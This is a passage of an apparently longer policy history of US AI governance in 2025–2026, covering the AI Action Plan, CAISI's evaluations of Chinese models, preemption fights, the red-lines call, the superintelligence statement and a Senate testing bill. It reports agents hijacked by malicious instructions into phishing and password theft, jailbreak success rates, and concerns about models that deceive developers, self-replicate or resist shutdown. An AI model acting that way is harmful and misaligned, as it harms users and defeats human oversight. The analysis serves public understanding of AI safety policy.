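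Under the plan, a company whose model helped novices make a pathogen could therefore choose to have federal testers examine it before release, and federal screening and emergency plans could apply afterwards. The plan's only passage on the decision to release a model concerns open models, whose weights anyone can download. The White House wanted to encourage these models, but wrote that whether and how to release a model was "fundamentally up to the developer". The passage was probably not written with weapons tests in mind, but it makes no exception for a model that fails one.

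### Where the White House did want enforcement

Judging by the rest of the Plan, neither a general preference for voluntary measures nor a lack of legal authority explains very well why the administration left out a stopping rule.

The White House wanted enforcement mechanisms for DNA orders "rather than relying on voluntary attestation", yet it relied on AI developers' voluntary cooperation to test models that might help someone misuse that DNA. A reasonable defence of this difference is that suppliers can compare an order with a list of dangerous sequences, while nobody had an agreed list of dangerous test results for AI models. That would justify a delay in setting thresholds, but the Plan does not propose to develop any.

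The government's own purchases are a clearer case. The White House wanted agencies to buy large language models only from developers who kept them objective and free from "top-down ideological bias". Trump signed an order requiring this on the day the Plan came out. According to the House Science Committee, a developer can comply with the order's neutrality requirement by releasing certain information about the model, such as its evaluations. The condition is mild, but a company that ignores it can lose the government as a customer, and Trump did not need a new statute to impose it. He could have used a similar order to stop agencies from buying from a company that released a model CAISI had found dangerous.

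Other parts of the Plan would have weakened existing limits. The White House wanted a review of the Federal Trade Commission's investigations and orders to find any that unduly burdened AI innovation. The Commission enforces the law against deceptive business practices, one of the few ways to punish a company that lied about its voluntary safety tests. The review would not necessarily have affected such cases, but it gave companies less reason to fear them.

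The Plan is also unfriendly to international limits. The White House supported "like-minded nations" working together, but complained that too many efforts at the United Nations, the G7 and other bodies had promoted burdensome regulation or vague codes of conduct, or had come under the influence of Chinese companies. American diplomats were to argue for approaches that favour innovation and counter authoritarian influence. By January 2026 Kratsios was using broader language, telling Congress that the administration continued to "push back against global AI governance" (*Statement before the Subcommittee on Research and Technology*, 2026). A treaty on halts would be a form of global AI governance, even if it placed little burden on ordinary products.

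The export control passage might nevertheless have helped such a treaty. The White House wanted to explore features that verify an advanced chip's location, so that officials could tell whether smugglers had taken it to China. Inspectors checking a mutual pause would similarly need to find undeclared clusters. Location checks would not reveal Chinese-made chips or what a chip is computing, but they would make it harder to hide a large cluster built from American hardware.

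### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

CAISI's first major publication after the Plan, on 30 September 2025, was a study of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The American models were OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4.

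The best American model outperformed the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the American model solved over 20 percent more tasks. In CAISI's security tests, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as American frontier models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. In a simulation, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, the same DeepSeek model responded to 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

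The 8 percent figure matters more for a tripwire on American developers than the 94 percent figure that drew attention. A model that answers about one in 12 malicious requests under an already common trick does not meet Karnofsky's standard for safeguards. That failure would justify a halt only if the model also had the dangerous capability. NIST published these figures to compare countries and set no required level for either.

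In December, CAISI published a second evaluation, of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released on 6 November. The table gives some of the scores from NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, as percentages of tasks solved.

| Test | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | Kimi K2 Thinking | DeepSeek V3.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cybersecurity (CVE-Bench) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 50.5 | 36.7 |
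| Cybersecurity (Cybench) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| Software engineering (SWE-bench Verified) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 56.2 | 54.8 |
| Advanced science questions (GPQA) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 83.8 | 79.3 |
| Mathematics (SMT 2025) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 93.1 | 86.2 |

NIST concluded that Kimi was the most capable Chinese model at its release but still behind the leading American ones. The comparison with American models is fair for cybersecurity and software but less so for science and mathematics, where Kimi beat Opus 4 on both of the tests shown and GPT-5 on one.

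These studies continued AISI's technical work, but they could not have been used to block a release. CAISI published its results on Moonshot's model five weeks after the model became available, and anyone could already download the weights. The developers of Claude and o1 had at least received the results of the 2024 tests before release. The main findings on the two Chinese developers' models cover performance, security and censorship, and don't establish whether the models could help a novice make a biological weapon.

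When a foreign model tested badly, the practical consequence was a warning to buyers. Lutnick cited the DeepSeek study in calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI tested more Chinese models in 2026, but the Wilson Center found that the public record did not yet show how agencies used the findings when buying systems or protecting infrastructure.

Lutnick also said that American AI "dominates" and that DeepSeek was "trailing far behind". If so, the argument about China was a weak reason to refuse a short halt. The Kimi scores suggest that the lead was smaller than he implied. A month after the scores were published, Kratsios told Congress that the gap had already begun to close significantly by 2024.

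### Progress by January 2026

On 14 January 2026, almost six months after the Plan came out, Kratsios told a subcommittee of the House Science Committee that the administration had "moved from strategy to execution". His examples were a request for public comments on regulations that hold back AI, a programme to combine federal scientific data with supercomputers, faster construction, and an export programme that had not yet formally launched. The committee's briefing paper added research grants and education schemes. Neither gave a count of finished recommendations, and none of the examples placed a limit on a frontier developer.

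The best count of the Plan's implementation comes from the Wilson Center, which found that by 27 August 2026 the administration had completed a public output for seven of the 103 recommendations and partly implemented 54. Work on nine was in progress, and the center could not verify the other 33 from public sources. On DNA screening, the Plan's strictest proposal on biological risk, it found neither the new enforcement mechanisms nor the data-sharing scheme for suppliers, though it allowed that some work might not be public. A screening framework from 2024 still applied, and it relies on suppliers to attest that they follow it.

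CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* (2026). Representative Jay Obernolte, the Republican who chaired the January hearing, thought CAISI would eventually need close to $100 million a year.

At the hearing, Obernolte asked whether Congress should establish CAISI by statute so that each new president would not have to start again. Kratsios did not answer directly. According to Lima-Strong's *OSTP Director Kratsios Testifies on Trump AI Action Plan* (2026), he said the administration had reframed a safety institute as one for standards and innovation, and that standards should be its focus. By that summer he was also stressing model testing and agreed that CAISI could use more money.

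### The moratorium on state laws

While the White House was writing the Plan, Congress was considering preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. In May, the House had passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of Trump's main tax and spending bill. Such a bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate, but its provisions must affect the federal budget. The Senate Commerce Committee's version of 5 June tied the moratorium to $500 million in new funding for broadband networks, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*.

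Duffy reported for CNN, in *US Senate votes to strike controversial AI regulation moratorium*, that the provision would in effect have prevented states from enforcing many existing and proposed laws, including rules on sexually explicit and political deepfakes. It would also have covered future laws, so until the mid-2030s no state could have required developers to hold back a dangerous model. The bill included no federal requirement to do so.

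Kratsios and Sacks supported the moratorium, which was the top priority for Microsoft, Meta and other large technology companies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strike AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025). Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now* reported that opponents included legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors. Republican senators worried about their own states' laws and about losing the broadband grants, according to Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025).

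Ted Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee, tried to save the moratorium through a deal with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who worried that it would block state laws on child safety and privacy. They agreed to shorten the moratorium to five years and exempt some laws. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, called the result "Section 230 on steroids" (Section 230 shields online platforms from liability for users' posts), according to IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*. Blackburn then abandoned the deal and joined Cantwell in proposing to remove the moratorium. Early on 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, as Reuters' *US Senate strikes AI regulation ban from Trump megabill* (2025) reported.

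The 99-1 margin makes opposition to preemption look stronger than it was. Cruz himself voted to remove the provision once the deal had failed, and he did not give up on the idea. The debate was also mostly about harms other than those from dangerous models. After the vote, Cantwell spoke of robocalls, deepfakes and autonomous vehicles, and welcomed the chance to write a federal framework that "accelerates U.S. leadership" in AI, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. The vote shows that senators would not block state AI laws while Congress had no federal law to replace them, but it is weak evidence of whether they wanted any government, state or federal, to stop a dangerous model.

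### From the funding lever to the December order

The Plan also sought to limit state AI laws, but by other means. The White House wrote that federal AI money should not go to states with "burdensome" AI regulations, though the government should not interfere with "prudent laws" that were not unduly restrictive. The Office of Management and Budget would work with agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding discretionary grants, and the Federal Communications Commission would consider whether state laws interfered with its own powers. The Plan does not define "burdensome" or "prudent", so a state considering a tripwire could not have known whether its law would count as one or the other.

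Trump went much further on 11 December 2025. The order published as the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) made it federal policy to sustain American AI dominance through a "minimally burdensome" national framework. A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so Trump told other parts of the government to put pressure on the states:

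- The Attorney General was to set up a task force within 30 days whose only job was to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department was to publish a list of "onerous" state laws within 90 days, and to make the states on it ineligible for some of their remaining broadband money.
- Other agencies were to consider withholding discretionary grants unless states agreed not to enforce such laws.
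- Kratsios and Sacks were to draft a bill for Congress to preempt state laws that conflicted with the policy.

The draft bill was to exempt lawful state rules on child safety, data centre infrastructure and a state's own purchases of AI from preemption. The Federal Register text leaves room for further exemptions but does not list laws against catastrophic risks. State rules on chatbots for children would therefore have been safer from preemption than rules on chatbots that could help make a nerve agent. A state could still have refused to host a data centre, although the developer could then have built in another state.

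In one section, Trump told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal "reporting and disclosure standard" for AI models that would replace conflicting state rules. He had ended Biden's reporting duty on his first day in office, but 11 months later he was willing to consider a new federal one if it would displace those of the states. The standard could have produced useful reports or merely removed the existing ones, depending on what the Commission wrote.

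Kratsios defended preemption at the January hearing by arguing that 50 sets of rules favour large companies, which can afford the lawyers, over start-ups. But Microsoft and Meta had wanted the moratorium more than almost anything else, which suggests that they did not see state laws as an advantage. Like Vance's argument about incumbents, Kratsios's argument has little force for frontier models, because few small firms can afford to train them.

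Representative Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, thought the order was unconstitutional and objected to blocking the states while Congress passed nothing. She cited Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, who had said that an executive order could not preempt a state legislature. Obernolte, who supported preemption, read the order as an admission that Congress would have to act. Kratsios described the planned exemptions but avoided details of the proposal, according to Roll Call's *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics* (2026). The administration sent Congress a framework in March 2026.

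### Continuity or deregulation

Readers of the Plan disagreed about how far it departed from Biden's policy. Obernolte stressed continuity, pointing out that AISI and CAISI performed many of the same functions and that the Plan matched much of what a bipartisan House task force had recommended in December 2024. The House Science Committee noted that it had approved a bill in 2024 to authorise a similar testing centre. On this view, the government was still building the ability to find dangerous capabilities, although the name and the rhetoric had changed.

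Others saw the Plan mainly as deregulation. McDermott Will & Emery's first lesson for clients was the Plan's emphasis on speed, through fewer regulations and quicker permits. Lofgren said that the Plan "only minimally addresses the risks of AI" and that the administration had not acted on those the Plan did address.

Obernolte's reading is accurate for the tests themselves but less accurate for the law around them, because Biden had required companies to report the results of their own tests and the Plan did not restore that duty. Trump did not remove a federal power to stop a dangerous model, however, because Biden never had one. The larger change was in plans for binding law. The Biden White House had called voluntary commitments a first step towards it, while Trump's White House planned no binding law for frontier developers and tried to stop the states from passing their own.

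### Where this left halts and bans

By the end of 2025 the administration had accepted two premises behind a tripwire halt, that frontier models might soon help people make weapons and that government experts should test for this. It had not agreed that a test result should ever oblige a company to do anything. The Biden administration had not imposed such an obligation either, but its weak legal authority was a plausible excuse. That excuse is less plausible for the Plan, which could have recommended asking Congress for more authority, and whose drafters were ready to use purchasing rules and grant conditions for other purposes.

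Kratsios came closest to giving a reason. According to Lima-Strong's transcript, he told the January hearing that AI regulation should be specific to each sector and use, and that a "one-size-fits-all" approach was not the best way to deal with the new technologies. A tripwire does not fit his approach because it applies to a general-purpose model before anyone knows who will use it or for what. However, he was answering a question about obstacles to innovation, and nobody had asked him about a model that failed a weapons test.

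It was still possible that the administration would stop a model. CAISI's tests gave it a way to notice a danger, and export law gave it a power it had not yet used for this purpose. But it had not agreed on what would trigger a stop or on the terms for resuming, so it would have to improvise.

The AI Action Plan does not mention superintelligence, but a ban on it would have required the White House to give up two of the Plan's aims. The Plan says that "America must have the most powerful AI systems in the world", and it calls for public funding of research into "new and transformative paradigms" that would make AI more capable. The White House may not have had superintelligence in mind, since the Plan also promises that AI will complement workers and not replace them. If the White House did expect systems that could outdo humans at nearly everything, it wanted American companies to build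 them first.

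## Autumn 2025: the United Nations, the superintelligence statement and a bill to block deployment

On 22 September 2025, as world leaders gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly, more than 200 prominent people called on governments to agree on "red lines" that AI must not cross. A week later, two senators introduced a bill to bar developers from deploying the largest models unless they let the government test them. In October, a much larger group demanded a prohibition on superintelligence. The Trump administration had until then mostly talked about regulation in general, but people were now asking the federal government directly for binding limits on dangerous models and on superintelligence.

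### The call for red lines

The first signatories of the Global Call for AI Red Lines included ten Nobel laureates and scientists at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to The Star's *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* (2025). They wanted governments to agree on "do-not-cross" limits by the end of 2026, according to the campaign's *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025).

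Two nonprofits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, run the Global Call for AI Red Lines. On its website, they define a red line as a prohibition on a use or behaviour of AI too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. They want scientists and diplomats to settle the particular lines and do not endorse any themselves, but they give examples. Some of these resemble a tripwire halt, and others are closer to a superintelligence ban.

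| Example | What it would forbid | Closest idea |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Deploying a system that helps people develop them | Tripwire halt, for release only |
| Cyberattacks | Releasing, without controls, agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure | Tripwire halt, for release only |
| Self-replication | Developing or deploying a system that can copy or greatly improve itself without explicit human authorization | Somewhere between the two |
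| Termination | Developing a system that people cannot shut down at once if they lose control of it | Superintelligence ban, if such a system could resist shutdown |
| Nuclear command | Letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons | Neither, since this limits a use |

The weapons example has no terms for resuming, but a developer could presumably release the model once it no longer gave dangerous help. The termination example is stricter because, before building a system, a developer would need good reason to believe it could shut the system down. Nobody may be able to give that assurance for a system much more capable than its makers.

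The organisers expected a treaty to set the limits and each country to write them into its own law, with licences, safety audits and severe penalties. They expected an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency to check that companies and countries complied. By mid-2026 the signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several senior Chinese academics. The Chinese developer Z.ai (Zhipu) had signed as an organisation.

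The campaign tried to show that the US government had already moved partway toward binding limits on AI. Its best example was the 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi on nuclear weapons. It also cited the AI Action Plan, which called for tests that governments could use to set thresholds, although the White House had not proposed any. The campaign's website later listed Vice President Vance among the leaders who had voiced support for binding international guardrails, which is hard to reconcile with his Paris speech.

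### Trump's offer on biological weapons

The day after the campaign's launch, President Trump told the General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention by "pioneering an AI verification ...". The convention has banned the development of biological weapons since 1975, but it has no inspection body to check that members comply. Trump blamed "reckless experiments overseas" for the COVID-19 pandemic and said he hoped the UN could play a constructive role in the new system.

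The offer was surprising because the United States had rejected a draft verification protocol in 2001 and had been reluctant to discuss the subject since. It also contained very little detail, as the Council on Foreign Relations observed. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), by a specialist who has attended the convention's meetings for 29 years, notes that Trump spent less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech on biological weapons and that the White House published no plan. But Trump appeared to read the main passage from a prepared text, so it was probably agreed policy rather than improvisation.

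Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, urged the convention's members to stop analysing the details of the proposal and use the political opening. They had a chance to do so in December, when a working group met in Geneva. Its draft report provided for a new group to develop compliance and verification measures, possibly legally binding ones. The United States submitted no paper on Trump's idea. The working group did not finish its report, and Russia then blocked the agenda of the members' annual meeting.

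On 15 December, Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, spoke at a lunchtime event in Geneva. The flyer, UNODA's *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), advertised a discussion of how AI could help implement, verify and enforce the convention. According to The Trench, DiNanno suggested that AI could help governments fill in their declarations, flag worrying research, watch supply chains and screen orders for synthetic DNA, and that it might "possibly support eventual verification measures". In the last paragraph of his speech, which dealt with verification itself, he called for new thinking and did not mention AI.

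Trump's offer was to use AI to police a weapons treaty, so it is not evidence that he would have accepted limits on AI. It does show that his administration did not object to every form of international verification. If the United States let foreign inspectors check its biological laboratories, it would have more difficulty arguing that inspectors must never enter its data centres. However, neither Trump nor DiNanno offered to open American laboratories.

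### What Kratsios ruled out

On 24 September, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, spoke for the United States in a Security Council debate on AI. He spoke after Yoshua Bengio, who told the council that some AI systems could surpass most humans at most cognitive tasks in as little as five years if current trends continued. Bengio thought this might lead to systems that nobody could control. He supported red lines and wanted research on how to verify agreements between countries that do not trust each other.

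Kratsios thanked Bengio for his briefing and then rejected much of its substance. According to the United Nations transcript, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), he described "so-called existential risk", social equity and "climate catastrophism" as ideological fixations and dangers to progress. He also said, "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control". Sources differ on the few words about global governance that followed.

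The transcript, which speech-recognition software produced, has him rejecting centralized control "in global governance of AI". The UN's press summary, *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*, has the same wording. But Axios (2025) and the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* quote him as rejecting "centralized control and global governance of AI". Only the second wording means that he objected to global governance altogether, and not just to one way of governing AI internationally.

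His later statements support the second version. AFP's *U.S. 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that he rejected global governance of AI at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026 and said the administration had taken this position many times. The red lines campaign had hoped governments would endorse some first limits there.

Kratsios's and Trump's positions were compatible. Trump wanted an international effort to use AI against biological weapons, while Kratsios objected to international bodies controlling AI. But Trump's proposal would have needed some shared control of at least one AI system. If an American model indicated that another country was hiding a weapons programme, that country would want to know who had trained the model, how often it was wrong and whether anyone had tampered with it. At the Geneva event, a representative of a nongovernmental organisation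 asked how to ensure such a system worked, and the officials avoided the question. A system "that everyone can trust" would probably need common standards and outside testing, which is a modest form of international governance.

Kratsios's position rules out an international agency that could license models or order an American company to stop training one. It also rules out the inspectorate that the red lines campaign wanted, at least if it had authority over companies. No such body existed. The General Assembly had set up a scientific panel and an annual dialogue on AI in August 2025, according to UNRIC's *The artificial intelligence we want*, but neither could give a company orders.

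A treaty between the United States and China would not have to give power to any international body. Each country could halt its own companies under its own law and send inspectors to the other, as the United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear forces under the New START treaty. In the same speech, Kratsios praised "the prudence and cooperation of statesmen" and "the independence and sovereignty of nations". Those principles are compatible with an agreement between two governments, although he was not proposing one.

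His other remarks make it doubtful that he would have wanted such a bargain, since a country has little reason to negotiate a halt over a danger it considers imaginary. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* traces the administration's opposition to global rules partly to scepticism about existential risks. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) argued that AI policy focused on "safety and speculative risks" protects large companies from competition and leaves developing countries behind. He also warned against abandoning AI as countries had abandoned nuclear power.

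Kratsios did not mention China in his Security Council statement. Vance had worried in May that China would not stop if the United States did, and a verified agreement might have eased that worry. It would not have addressed Kratsios's objections, which were to the rule-makers and their reasons for making rules. At the same meeting, China's executive vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, supported a central role for the UN and said that AI must remain under human control. His speech made the United States look like the main obstacle to discussing a halt, though it does not show that China would have accepted one.

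Kratsios acknowledged that improper use of AI could "erode deterrence" and have destabilising effects. He did not necessarily mean biological weapons and cyberattacks, the dangers CAISI was testing for, when he referred to existential risk. His speech is therefore strong evidence against US support for an international halt, but much weaker evidence about a domestic one.

### A changed vote on autonomous weapons

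At the same debate, Secretary-General António Guterres repeated his call for a binding treaty by 2026 to ban lethal autonomous weapons that select and attack targets without human control. The General Assembly has voted on the subject every year since 2023, and the United States reversed its vote in 2025.

The United States voted for the UN resolutions on autonomous weapons in December 2023, which passed by 152 votes to 4, and in December 2024, which passed by 166 to 3. In 2025 it joined Russia, Israel and North Korea in voting against a third resolution, which more than 150 countries supported. None of the three banned a weapon or created a legal duty. The first commissioned a report from the Secretary-General on countries' views, the second arranged talks in New York, and the third called for progress towards negotiating an agreement.

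US policy changed less than the votes suggest. The Biden administration had also opposed a treaty ban, preferring a political declaration on responsible military use, which it launched in 2023. Unlike the Trump administration, however, it was willing to support more discussion. The later text was also somewhat more ambitious, and the United States was voting against many UN resolutions in 2025, including some unrelated to AI. The vote fits Kratsios's hostility to international rule-making, but it concerned weapons, not the development of frontier models.

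### The Statement on Superintelligence

On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter of 2023, published the Statement on Superintelligence. The whole demand fits in one sentence. It begins, "We call for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", and sets two conditions that must be met before anyone lifts the prohibition:

- "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably"
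- "strong public buy-in"

The preamble describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. It says that many leading companies aim to build it within ten years, and it lists concerns ranging from unemployment and lost freedoms to human extinction. It also welcomes AI tools that could improve health and prosperity, so the signatories were not asking for a halt to all AI development. Their 2025 demand was narrower than the pause letter, which had covered every model more powerful than GPT-4, but it had no time limit.

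The first condition would keep the prohibition in place while experts disagreed about safety. Under the second, the public could refuse superintelligence even if scientists agreed that it would be safe, perhaps because people did not want machines to take over most work. A tripwire does not require public consent, since the developer may proceed as soon as the safeguards are good enough.

The statement does not specify who would judge either condition. A government could ask a national academy to assess the scientific consensus and hold a referendum to measure public support, but it could also appoint a friendly panel and commission a poll. The statement also sets no compute limit or other criterion that regulators could check before a company had built the forbidden system. Omitting these details probably helped attract signatures, since people who disagreed about enforcement could all sign.

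More than 800 people signed at first, and the number later passed 100,000. The signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell, as well as Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and Prince Harry. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck also signed. So did Susan Rice, who had been President Obama's national security adviser and later ran domestic policy for Biden, and Mike Mullen, a retired admiral and former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

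The list shows that support for a ban crossed party lines and extended beyond people who already worked on AI safety. Bannon's signature mattered most for a Republican administration because he had a large audience among Trump's supporters. But he no longer worked for Trump, and none of the best-known signatories could change federal policy. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not sign.

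No reply from the White House or David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, is known. The closest to a reply is a comment from Dean Ball, who helped write the AI Action Plan and left the White House in August. He dismissed the statement as too vague to turn into policy. He was speaking for himself, but his objection is a good one, because a law would have to settle the details that the statement leaves out.

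Supporters could reasonably answer that a public demand normally comes before a draft law, and that nobody expects a petition to include inspection procedures. The hardest question is still whether scientists could ever agree that a system was safe before anyone had built it. If they could not, a conditional prohibition would become permanent in practice.

In August, Sacks wrote on X that the "Doomer narratives were wrong", because no company had raced ahead with a model that rapidly improved itself into a godlike superintelligence. He said several companies had models of similar ability. A week before the statement, he accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to win regulations that would suit it. If he thought that superintelligence was not close and that those who warned about it were often seeking an advantage, he had little reason to support a ban. But his first argument depended on the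 evidence of 2025, and he might have changed his mind if AI had started to improve itself quickly.

### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed licensing in 2023, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act on 29 September 2025. The bill applies to developers of "advanced" AI systems, which it defines as those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same as the general threshold in Biden's order. The Energy Department would have 90 days after enactment to set up a programme to evaluate these systems.

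The Energy Department runs the national laboratories that design nuclear weapons, so it has large computers and staff cleared to handle classified information. Under the bill, the department would run classified tests, try to break through each model's safeguards as a determined adversary would, and arrange third-party assessments. It would look for signs that a model might escape human control, deceive its developer, help an enemy or threaten critical infrastructure. Each developer would receive a report on its own systems.

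A developer would have to take part and hand over whatever the department requested, which could include the model's code, training data and weights. This would go far beyond the reports Biden had required, and beyond the access Anthropic and OpenAI had granted voluntarily. A company that did not comply could not deploy its system. The fine for breaking these rules would be at least $1 million a day, which had been the maximum in the Romney group's 2024 bill.

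The bar on deployment depends on whether a developer cooperates, not on test results, so it is not a tripwire halt. If a developer gave the department everything it asked for, and the tests showed that the model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, the developer would still have met its obligations and the bar would not have stopped it from releasing the model.

| Part of a tripwire halt | In the bill |
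| --- | --- |
| Condition | More than 10²⁶ operations of training compute, with no threshold for dangerous capabilities |
| Who measures | The Energy Department, with third-party assessments |
| Duty to stop | No deployment by a developer that fails to take part or to hand over requested material |
| Terms for resuming | The developer complies with the programme |
| Enforcement | A fine of at least $1 million a day |

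The bill would not stop training either. A company could refuse to take part, use its model internally and train a larger one without breaking the deployment rule. This gap would matter a lot for a model that could do AI research, because its developer might gain more from using it than from selling it.

The Romney group's bill is closer to a tripwire halt because its review office could have prohibited deployment based on test results. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill has better measurement, wider access and a broader list of dangers, including loss of control. Combining the two would have created most of a tripwire halt for deployment but left training largely unrestricted.

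Hawley and Blumenthal may have intended to add the missing part later. Within 360 days of enactment, the Energy Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight, based on the programme's findings, which could recommend standards or licences. Testing first answers one objection to earlier proposals, that nobody knew which test results should block a model. But Congress would have to pass another law before a bad result had any automatic consequence. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

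Unlike the earlier federal proposals, the bill names superintelligence. It defines it as a system that can work independently for long periods towards broad goals, match or exceed humans in most domains, and potentially modify itself in ways that get around human control. A system would need all of these features, but the definition is still broader than the October statement's because the system would not have to outperform people at nearly everything.

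The bill tells the Energy Department to help Congress judge whether superintelligence is likely and to develop options for preventing or managing it, including "potential nationalization", but it does not prohibit superintelligence. Under nationalisation the government would take over the most advanced projects, whereas a prohibition would stop anyone from having them. Hawley and Blumenthal left that choice for later, but they treated superintelligence as something the government might have to prevent, while the White House was calling existential risk an ideological fixation.

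The Senate did not vote on the bill in 2025, and the White House has no recorded position on it. Its sponsors were the same two senators as in 2023, so it is not evidence that support had grown. Hawley's continued involvement shows that a Republican could support Trump and still want compulsory testing of frontier models. In his December order against state AI laws, Trump called for a "minimally burdensome" federal framework. The bill's programme would probably not have met that description, because it would have had access to every large developer's model weights.

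### What the polls measured

The public agreed with Hawley and Blumenthal, at least on testing. These three surveys of American adults had large samples but quite different questions.

| Survey | Sample | Question, in short | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pew Research Center, August 2024, published April 2025 | 5,410 | Is the bigger worry that the government will go too far in regulating AI, or not far enough? | 58% not far enough, 21% too far |
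| Gallup, April–May 2025 | 3,128 | Should the government keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or put speed first even if that means fewer rules? | 80% rules, 9% speed |
| Future of Life Institute, September–October 2025 | 2,000 | Should anyone develop superhuman AI, and if so, when? | 64% not until it is proven safe and controllable, or never |

The Gallup result is the most useful for judging support for safety rules because the question told people that AI might develop more slowly, and four in five still chose the rules. In the same survey, about seven in ten wanted independent experts to test AI systems for safety. But the question about rules combined AI safety with data security, so some people may have been thinking about their bank details rather than weapons. It also did not cover whether the government should be able to stop a company.

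The Future of Life Institute's 64 percent combines people who never want superhuman AI with people who would accept it after proof of safety. Someone in the second group might be equally happy with a law that required tests before release, so the figure may overstate support for a ban, which the institute was campaigning for when it published the figure. Only 5 percent in that survey wanted fast development with little regulation. That finding is safer because it does not depend on how the institute grouped the other answers.

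The wording of a question can easily move people between these positions. "Companies should prove that a powerful AI is safe before they build it" sounds like an ordinary safety rule, such as those for medicines, while "The government should ban AI that is smarter than people" sounds much more drastic. Yet the two could have the same effect for years if nobody could supply the proof. Adding "even if China builds it first" would probably lower support for both, and mentioning extinction would probably raise it. A percentage for "support for a ban" therefore means little without the wording of the question.

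The surveys also record what people choose but not how much they care. Most respondents had probably never thought about training compute or deceptive models, and a politician who ignored the 80 percent in Gallup's survey would not necessarily lose votes. The results still show that the administration's resistance to AI rules did not reflect a public demand for speed. The administration could have gone considerably further, particularly on testing, without upsetting most voters.

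### A halt at home, a ban nowhere

After September 2025, the administration was more likely to accept a tripwire halt as an American law than as an international one. Kratsios had ruled out giving an international body authority over American companies, but neither he nor Trump had said that the federal government should never stop a model. A Senate bill would have given the government the access it needed to find a dangerous model. But even the bill's sponsors had not yet written a rule that would stop a developer because of a bad test result.

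This separation would have been a problem for anyone worried about China, because a purely domestic halt would have delayed only the United States, which was the outcome Vance feared. The administration could have avoided this with a bilateral agreement, and its statements did not rule one out, but it would first have had to accept that the danger was real.

Kratsios's attack on "so-called existential risk" is the best evidence that the administration would have refused a superintelligence ban. He made it while speaking for the United States, after Bengio had explained the danger to the same meeting. The administration's silence after the October statement adds little evidence, since governments ignore most petitions. Outside the White House, some of Trump's most prominent allies now wanted a ban that his advisers did not consider worth discussing.

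## 2026: an export order stops a model, and Washington chooses a voluntary accord

At the end of 2025 the Trump administration opposed international control of AI. It had no rule for stopping an American model that failed a safety test, but it had not ruled out doing so. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law to force a model off the market three days after its launch. By the autumn Trump was refusing to slow AI development. The heads of several leading companies wanted more government oversight, but he left those companies to police themselves.

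### The June order on early access

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Less than two weeks earlier, he had postponed a White House ceremony because he worried that a similar policy could weaken America's lead in technology, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). Most of the order, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is about defending computer systems against attackers who use AI. Section 3, which covers the models themselves, gave federal agencies 60 days to complete two tasks.

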